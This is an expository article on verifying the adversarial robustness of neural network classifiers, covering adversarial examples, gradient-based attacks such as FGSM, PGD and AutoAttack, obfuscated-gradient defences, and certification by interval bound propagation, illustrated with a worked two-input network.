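# Verifying the adversarial robustness of neural networks: from the first adversarial examples to certified bounds for classifiers and controllers

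## What it means to prove that a network is robust

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. Researchers most often try to prove adversarial robustness. An image classifier is robust at an image if no sufficiently small change to the image alters the class that the network assigns. Ordinary classifiers often fail this requirement. Many images have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered copies that look the same to a person but that the network misclassifies.

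Testing cannot prove that a network is robust, because a proof has to cover every allowed change to the input and there are too many to test. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it has up to 17 possible values, and the count of possible pictures can have more than 3,700 digits.

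### The network and the property

Most of this work concerns feed-forward ReLU classifiers. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines such a network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), to each entry of the result, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Each of these entries is a hidden neuron. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

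Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x, and let y be the correct class of x. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input coordinate, and the perturbation set contains every input within that radius:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

Because the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the set is a box, known in mathematics as the ℓ∞ ball. For images, authors usually give ε as a fraction of the pixel range, so the eight steps above become 8/255. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also exclude any part of the box outside the valid pixel range, since no real image has such pixel values. Other ways of measuring the change give other shapes (with two inputs, a diamond or a circle instead of a square), but the box is the usual choice in work on training networks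 for verification.

The margin against a rival class j is the correct class's logit minus the rival's:

m_j(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)

The network is robust at x within radius ε if m_j(x′) > 0 for every rival class j and every x′ in B(x, ε). Let m* be the smallest margin over all rivals and all inputs in the box. The network is then robust exactly when m* > 0, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The same reduction works for other properties. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that a few extra layers at the end of a network can turn any combination of linear conditions on its outputs, joined by "and" or "or", into a single output that must stay positive.

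*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the definition in which y is the class the network assigns to x, not the true class. A network that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, and does so throughout the box, is robust at that picture under this variant but not under the definition that uses the true class. The two definitions agree wherever the network classifies the original input correctly.

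### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which lies in [−1, 1]. This square is the perturbation set of radius 1 around the input (0, 0). Two hidden neurons compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the margin is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2. One can read this as a classifier with two classes, in which the correct class always has logit 2.5 and its rival has logit h1 + h2. (Bunel and colleagues explain their methods on a toy of much the same build.) At the centre of the square both neurons output zero and the margin is 2.5. Does it stay positive on the whole square?

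The margin is smallest where h1 + h2 is largest. Each neuron outputs either zero or its own input, which leaves four cases:

- Both neurons output zero. The sum is 0.
- Only h1 is positive. The sum is x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- Only h2 is positive. The sum is x1 − x2, which is at most 2.
- Both are positive. The sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

So h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, and the margin never falls below 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. It reaches 0.5 at the input (1, 0), for instance, where both neurons output 1. The smallest margin is therefore exactly 0.5, and the property is true.

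In the last case, x2 cancels. Each neuron can reach 2, h1 at (1, 1) and h2 at (1, −1), but whenever one is at 2 the other is at 0. A method that doesn't account for this link between the neurons will give a worse figure than 0.5.

### Bounding the smallest margin

Two neurons gave four cases, and each additional neuron can double that number. Even the smallest of the three networks tested in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) has about 8,300 hidden neurons. Finding m* exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Much of the field therefore works with bounds on m*.

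An attack is a search through the box for an input that the network gets wrong. The margin at every input in the box is at least m*, so each input the search tries gives an upper bound on m*. In the two-input network, the margin is 2.5 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (0.5, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 0). If an attack finds an input where the margin is zero or less, the network is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. A failed attack does not show whether the network is robust. Even if it tries (1, 0), where the margin reaches its true minimum of 0.5, the search does not rule out a lower margin elsewhere.

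Gowal and colleagues give an example of how a failed attack can mislead. They took a seemingly robust network and an image of a handwritten "eight", and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search within the same pixel limits then found an image that the network classified as a "two". Bunel and colleagues write that a verifier must prove that no counterexamples can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

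A relaxation gives a lower bound on m*. It replaces the network with a simpler description that allows every output the network can produce on the box, and usually some that it cannot. The minimum over this larger set is therefore at most m*. If that minimum is positive, so is m*, and the calculation is a certificate, meaning a proof that the property holds on the whole box. If it is negative, either the network fails somewhere on the box or the description was too loose. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that relaxation alone does not show how far the bound lies from the true minimum, so many cases end as "unknown".

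A complete verifier runs until it determines the sign of m*, so it ends with either a certificate or a counterexample. It does not need the exact value of m*. In the two-input network, a lower bound of 0.1 would have proved the property. The exact value, 0.5, also measures by how much the property holds.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe a verifier as a program that returns one of three results: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" when the property holds. They list termination, the requirement that the program always finishes, separately.

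A verifier must be sound, because a certificate from an unsound one proves nothing. But a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and useless. Methods based on relaxation alone are sound but incomplete, so their only error is failing to certify a network that is robust. An attack makes a poor verifier because it can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A program that returned "holds" whenever an attack failed would have wrongly certified the handwritten "eight".

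A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every question only if it has enough time, and experiments have time limits. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some questions, although it can resolve more if it runs longer. How to count the rest is a matter of convention. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a relaxation when the time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if the relaxation could not prove robustness either. This convention can make their published error rates too high, but not too low.

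### Three accuracies

Papers seldom report on single images. They report percentages of a test set, and three of these recur:

- Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack is often AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that researchers use as a common yardstick.
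- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network gives the correct class throughout the perturbation set.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical adversarial accuracy. If a sound verifier has certified an image, the network classifies every input in the box around it correctly, so no attack confined to the box can succeed, and the image also counts towards the empirical figure. The converse does not hold, because an attack may fail on an image that has not been proved safe. Similarly, the empirical figure cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the box includes the unperturbed image. The share of images at which the network is truly robust, which Tjeng and colleagues call its adversarial accuracy, lies between the certified and empirical figures.

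How much room this leaves depends heavily on the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. One network was trained with the paper's own method, and another with the method proposed in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). Both learned in part from the same teacher, a third network whose training used images produced by an attack and no provable bounds.

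| Network | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| Method of De Palma | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

For the first network, the true share of robust images lies between 65.20 and 68.38 percent. On the 3.18 percent in between, AutoAttack found no failure and the verifier produced no certificate. The second network is harder to verify, with a wider range of 59.80 to 69.97 percent. That range contains the whole of the first, so these figures do not determine which network is more robust.

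The teacher, the extreme case, has the best result of the three under attack, yet Melis and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to give a reliable percentage, but De Palma ran the same kind of check on 500 images, with a similar teacher and the same radius, and certified 1.2 percent. A certified accuracy near zero therefore does not show that a network is fragile, because the available verifiers may simply be unable to handle it.

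Sometimes the range narrows to a single value. Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38 percent of the test images and certified the rest, so the network's adversarial accuracy at that radius is exactly 95.62 percent.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack when both are measured on the same network, perturbation set and test images. One of De Palma's comparisons appears to break this rule, with 32.6 percent certified against 32.30 percent under AutoAttack on TinyImageNet, another image collection. According to a footnote, the certified figure covers only the first 500 test images.

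### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the stated set around the stated input. The two-input network is robust at (0, 0) within radius 1. Repeating the four cases with a general radius r gives a smallest margin of 2.5 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 1.25. At the input (1.3, 0), just outside that radius, the margin is −0.1 and the network predicts the rival class. The proof for radius 1 is still correct, because it does not cover this input.

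The same limit applies to images. A certificate for a radius of 2/255 does not cover a radius of 3/255. It also does not cover rotating the picture by a few degrees, because a small rotation can change individual pixels by far more than the radius allows. Nor does it apply to other pictures. A certified accuracy of 65.20 percent is the share of test images that each have their own proof, and a new photograph has no certificate until somebody runs the verifier on it. The true class of a new photograph is usually unknown, so the verifier can only check the variant of the property that Ren and colleagues use, which is that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the box. Proving this does not show that the prediction is right.

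## Attack experiments: finding the failures

Attack experiments came before certificates and motivated them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example", but attacks on learned classifiers were already about a decade old. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. Biggio and colleagues had also published evasion attacks earlier in 2013. Researchers were surprised by how small a change could fool a deep network.

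### The first search

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and picked a wrong class l. They wanted the shortest change r for which the network assigns x + r to class l while every pixel stays in the valid range. Solving that exactly is hard, so they solved an easier problem:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r in [0, 1]

The loss is the training loss, which is small when the network gives class l a high probability. The first term keeps the change small, the second moves the image towards class l, and the constant c sets the balance. They used a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, that respects the pixel limits, and tried different values of c to find a small change that still reached class l. Because a network's loss has many local minima, the result is an adversarial example but not necessarily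 the closest one.

The search succeeded on every network and image tested. One network was AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs. The paper shows randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet classified correctly before the change and all of which it labelled "ostrich" afterward. The distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples. That is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

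Their experiments on MNIST digits show how badly testing with random noise can overstate a network's robustness. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on two small networks with two hidden layers each. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent. Noise of 0.1, also larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors on either network.

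Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the examples depended on the particular network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and ran every network on the adversarial examples made for the others. Between 5.1 and 8.2 percent of the examples transferred across the two halves, a weak effect but larger than the 2.2 to 2.6 percent error rate from random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22 and 50 percent, while noise of that size still produced under 3 percent. An attacker without access to a network can therefore cause some errors in it by building examples on a substitute.

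### A first bound, and why it was useless

The same paper contains an early step towards certification. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For a layer with weight matrix W, the constant is at most the operator norm ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so it adds nothing. For a whole network φ with K layers, the factors multiply:

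‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·‖r‖, where L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

In the two-input network from the previous section, the hidden layer stretches every vector by √2, and adding up the two neurons contributes at most another √2, so the Lipschitz product is 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, so it must stay positive at every input within a straight-line distance of less than 1.25. This radius is exact, since the margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0). But the corners of the square lie √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, where the bound only guarantees a margin of at least 2.5 − 2.83 = −0.33. The bound therefore fails to prove robustness on the whole square, even though the true minimum margin there is 0.5.

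The result is far worse on a real network. Szegedy and colleagues give upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, leaving out the pooling and normalisation layers. A margin is the difference of two logits, so it can change by up to √2 times as much. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the bound therefore allows the margin to shift by about 4,400 when a single colour value changes by 1/255. Ordinary margins are far smaller, so the bound could not certify even the smallest possible change to a picture. It is so loose because each factor is calculated for the worst direction in its own layer, and the worst directions of successive layers need not align.

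The paper notes that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". It suggests penalising the bounds during training, and later researchers built networks with small Lipschitz constants.

### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples form extremely rare pockets that nevertheless lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions.

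Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average size of its weights is m. If each input moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every move pushes the sum in the same direction and the total change is ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so at a radius of 8/255 the sum shifts by about 96m. If the directions are random instead, most of the moves cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n, or about 1.7m. This would explain why heavy noise had so little effect on the MNIST networks.

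The argument leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ at each input coordinate shows whether raising that coordinate increases the loss on the correct class y. The attack moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible change in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish threes from sevens, and at a radius of 0.25 the attack raised its error from 1.6 to 99 percent. People can still read digits altered by that much because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

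This crude step works on many networks, which is decent evidence for the linear account. Its success shows that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is the only cause.

Because the attack takes little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it in training. They gave half the weight in the loss to the original images and half to freshly attacked copies. Error under the attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped; the error was still 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the kind of noise. The 17.9 percent was measured with the same one-step attack that generated the training images, so it does not show how the network performs against a stronger one.

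### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Writing θ for the network's weights, the aim of training is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst input in the box. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights that keep even the worst loss small. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network at every training step, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α, and after each step brings any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge:

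x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x^t, y)) )

Here Π is that correction, called the projection. PGD usually runs several times, each time from a different random point in the box.

On the two-input network, an attack that starts at (0.2, 0.1) finds the true minimum margin in one step. At the starting point, the hidden neurons output 0.3 and 0.1, and the margin is 2.1. Both neurons are positive, so the margin nearby equals 2.5 − 2·x1. To lower it, the attack raises x1 by the step size of 1 and leaves x2 unchanged. This gives (1.2, 0.1), which lies outside the square, so the projection moves the point back to (1, 0.1). The neurons now output 1.1 and 0.9, and the margin is 0.5.

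If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.1) instead, it never moves. Both neurons output zero there and at all nearby inputs, so the gradient is zero and PGD reports a margin of 2.5. The same happens everywhere in the left-hand quarter of the square, between its two diagonals. Random restarts solve the problem here, but they are not guaranteed to in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence for that hope. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They also conceded that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

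At each training step, adversarial training replaces the images with the worst versions that PGD finds and updates the weights on those. Here is how accurately two networks trained this way classified test images under attacks of increasing strength.

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
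| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

In each column, the network stays the same and only the attacker's effort increases. The table doesn't show how much further the figures would fall with more effort.

Adversarial training also lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unperturbed images by about eight points, from the 95.2 percent it reaches with ordinary training. Small networks trained this way learned to give every image the same class. At large radii, networks trained on one-step examples showed no robustness to PGD, which is a reason to be cautious about the earlier figure of 17.9 percent.

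### Defences that only stopped the attack

PGD gets stuck wherever the gradient is zero or misleading, and a defence can cause this without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose someone rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before passing them to the two-input network, and claims that this makes it robust at radius 1.3. The claim is false, because the input (1.3, 0) has margin −0.1. But the rounded network's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and nearly every run finds no adversarial example.

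Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem all over the published literature. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and concluded that seven depended on gradients that an attacker could not use. They distinguished three causes and built an attack for each:

- Some defences contain an operation like rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attack runs the real operation when computing the network's output, but pretends when computing the gradient that the operation leaves its input unchanged. In the rounding example, the step from (0.2, 0.1) then points towards larger x1 again, and PGD reaches the edge where the network fails.
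- Others change the image or the network at random, so that a single gradient is mostly noise. The attack averages gradients over many random draws.
- Defences that run a long optimisation loop on each input make gradients vanish or explode. The attack rewrites the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 9 percent for the six and to 55 percent for the seventh. Three of the six papers proposed combining the defence with adversarial training, which these figures leave out. Adversarial training with PGD, which was not among the seven, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues excluded two papers that offered proofs because the study covered only defences supported by experiments alone.

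All nine papers had argued that their defences would resist a well-informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues explain that this is hard to establish because one working attack refutes a defence, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. A defence is suspect if one-step attacks beat repeated ones, if attacks that ignore gradients beat those that use them, or if random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss. It is also suspect if a larger radius does not make the attack more successful, or if an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as sufficient evidence against obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation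 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot support a conclusive test.

### A standard attack

By 2020, new defences were appearing faster than anyone could design a custom attack for each. In response, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs without tuning.

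Croce and Hein first worked out why ordinary PGD overestimates robustness. Two causes are its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all logits by a large constant makes a network more confident without changing any prediction, so it can make PGD fail even though every adversarial example still exists. In a published CIFAR-10 defence, at the original logit scale, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to lower the measured robustness sharply.

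AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that start with steps of twice the perturbation radius. Whenever progress stalls, they halve the step size and return to the input with the highest loss so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the margin by a difference between logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 altered images and uses only the network's outputs, so obfuscated gradients do not hinder it.

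Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as "the minimal test" for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Where empirical robustness stands in 2026

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. In late 2020, RobustBench listed the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, slightly below the figure they had reported. The best network reached 65.87 percent, and four published defences scored below 2 percent.

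Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the list classifies 75.28 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6 percent when the images are unperturbed. It therefore misclassifies about one test image in four, either unperturbed or after a change of at most eight steps per colour value. The best ordinary networks classify 99.5 percent of unperturbed images correctly, nearly six points more. The average gap is larger. The 98 robust networks in this category have a mean accuracy of 87.49 percent on unperturbed images, which is 12 points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. None of the 98 is newer than 2024, which suggests that progress on this test has slowed or that researchers have stopped submitting.

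Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading entry in a RobustBench table from April 2026 reaches 42.66 percent. The same table shows why a fixed attack suite needs outside checks. MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network, scored 44.78 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to that operation, which substituted a simpler function in the gradient, lowered its score to 42.25 percent and moved it to second. MeanSparse also produced the 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10, which may be a little too high as well because it comes from AutoAttack alone.

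RobustBench invites such adapted attacks because researchers may otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack without making them more robust. It also excludes networks that involve randomness or an optimisation loop, which rules out some of the obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues described.

### How an honest attack can miss

The handwritten "eight" from Gowal and colleagues shows that an attack can fail even when nobody has obstructed it. The network used no rounding or randomness, and its training had included provable bounds. PGD still missed the counterexample, and Gowal and colleagues investigated why.

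They plotted the loss on a flat slice through the box that contained both the worst image PGD had found and the "two" from the exhaustive search. The "two" lay in a corner of the slice. PGD missed it partly because a step of fixed size overshoots the edge and the projection pulls it back, so the search bounces from edge to edge without settling in the corner. Shrinking the steps, as AutoAttack does, should help. Over a large part of the slice, the gradient also pointed away from the counterexample and towards the harmless image that PGD returned, which is harder to fix.

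On their best digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, PGD found failures on 2.11 percent of the 10,000 test images, and the exact solver could not certify 2.23 percent, so PGD missed failures on at most 12 images. At a radius of 0.3, the figures were 6.12 and 8.05 percent, which leaves up to 193 images on which PGD found no failure and the solver produced no proof. The solver may have run out of time on some of these. On networks that a solver can handle, the failure rate found by a strong attack is therefore often close to the true rate, but confirming this requires the solver.

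## Proof by interval arithmetic

An exact solver can determine whether an attack missed an adversarial example, but it is slow. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to prove robustness and one of the fastest. It takes the whole perturbation set as its input, instead of a single image, and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. It uses interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore described in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, long before deep learning.

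### From one layer to the next

IBP encloses the possible values at each layer in a box with centre μ and radius r, so neuron j lies within r_j of μ_j. At the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε.

Suppose the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. Write the value of neuron j as μ_j + d_j, where d_j can be anything from −r_j to r_j. Output i of the layer is then

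(Wμ + b)_i + Σ_j W_ij · d_j

The sum is largest when every d_j has its full size r_j and the same sign as its weight, which gives Σ_j |W_ij| · r_j. It is smallest when all the signs are reversed. The new box therefore has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The fast gradient sign method uses the same choice of signs to find the worst input for a linear classifier. For any one output on its own, the interval is exactly the range of values that the incoming box allows.

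ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so IBP applies it to the two endpoints, and an interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For example, [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3]. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid. The method is sound because each new box contains everything the layer can produce from the previous box, so the final box contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set.

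The last step is to bound the margin. One could bound the two logits separately and subtract the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound, but this can be wasteful. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], the correct logit is h + 1 and the rival's is h. The margin is always 1, yet the separate bounds give 1 − 2 = −1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the property. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, and z holds the last hidden neurons, then

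m_j = (w_y − w_j) · z + (b_y − b_j)

and IBP bounds this single expression. In the example, the two weights on h cancel before any interval enters the calculation, so the bound is 1.

An ordinary forward pass needs one matrix product per layer, while IBP needs two, Wμ and |W|r. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Their attack on the handwritten "eight" took 2,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

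Such a short calculation is also easy to check. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, that recomputes each interval from the ones before it and rejects any certificate that claims a tighter bound without further proof. Both the calculation and the check assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding every interval outwards keeps the exact value inside, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that the interval can still miss results that a computer gets by adding the same numbers in a different order.

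### The proof fails on the two-input network

In the two-input network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius 1 in each coordinate. The hidden weights are all 1 or −1, so both sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, have centre 0 and radius 2.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range on the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] each | [−2, 2] each |
| h1 and h2 | [0, 2] each | [0, 2] each |
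| h1 + h2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| Margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2 | [−1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

The lower bound on the margin is −1.5, so the proof fails although the property holds. The Lipschitz product gave a tighter bound of −0.33. For a square of radius r, the IBP bound is 2.5 − 4r, so the proof succeeds when r is below 0.625, half the true limit of 1.25.

Every interval in the table is exact until the two neurons are added. A box records only a range for each neuron, so IBP discards the information about which values of h1 and h2 occur together. The pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). IBP replaces this triangle with a square of twice the area, and the bound of −1.5 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2), which no input reaches.

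Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated, which is called the dependence problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with the function x − x on the interval [0, 1]. The function is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

### How the losses grow with depth

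Each layer starts from the box around the previous layer's outputs, including the parts that no input reaches, and adds more unreachable space. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight layers the square is back where it started, but the interval box is 16 times as wide as the square.

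No ReLU is involved in this example, and purely linear networks are in fact the easiest place to measure the loss. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare two radii for a linear network with L layers:

exact: |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε
IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε

In the exact formula, terms with opposite signs cancel before absolute values are taken, whereas the IBP formula takes absolute values first. Without the ReLUs, the hidden neurons of the two-input network sum to 2·x1, which has an exact radius of 2. IBP gives a radius of 4 because the x2 terms do not cancel.

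Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden neurons, and with 500 neurons it is about 0.056. Tightness falls much faster with depth, since with L layers it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down. Ten layers of 500 neurons therefore give an average IBP radius at least 1.8 million times the average exact one. Experiments on untrained ReLU networks showed the same exponential decline with depth.

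A related problem is the size of the boxes. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate that under a common way of choosing the initial weights, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by √n/4. The factor is 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, which has 32,768 inputs. Smaller initial weights can reduce this factor to 1, but Mao and colleagues point out that the tightness doesn't change, because the exact box shrinks by the same factor.

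Interval bounds remain loose after both ordinary and adversarial training. Mao and colleagues used very small boxes around the images and measured a tightness of 0.001 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at radius 2/255. Training on the interval bounds can raise the tightness to 0.98, but it reduces accuracy considerably.

### A tight network always exists

The looseness depends on how a network computes a function, and not only on the function. Suppose someone adds one neuron to the two-input network, so that the margin becomes

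m = 0.5 + ReLU(2 − h1 − h2)

On the square, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so the new ReLU does not change the margin, but it does tighten the interval bounds. IBP puts 2 − h1 − h2 in [−2, 2], and the ReLU cuts this to [0, 2]. The lower bound on the margin is now 0.5, which is exact, and the proof succeeds because it is positive.

Baader and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for every continuous function. Let Γ be a closed and bounded set of inputs, f a continuous function from Γ to the real numbers, and δ any positive error. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside Γ,

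[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

Here l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network. The same network works for every box, including single points, so it also approximates f to within δ.

The proof cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Clipping neurons like the one above keep each slice's contribution between 0 and δ/2, even in the interval calculation. On a given box, slices well below l always contribute δ/2 and slices well above u always contribute 0. Only the few slices near l and u can add error, so the computed bounds stay within δ of l and u.

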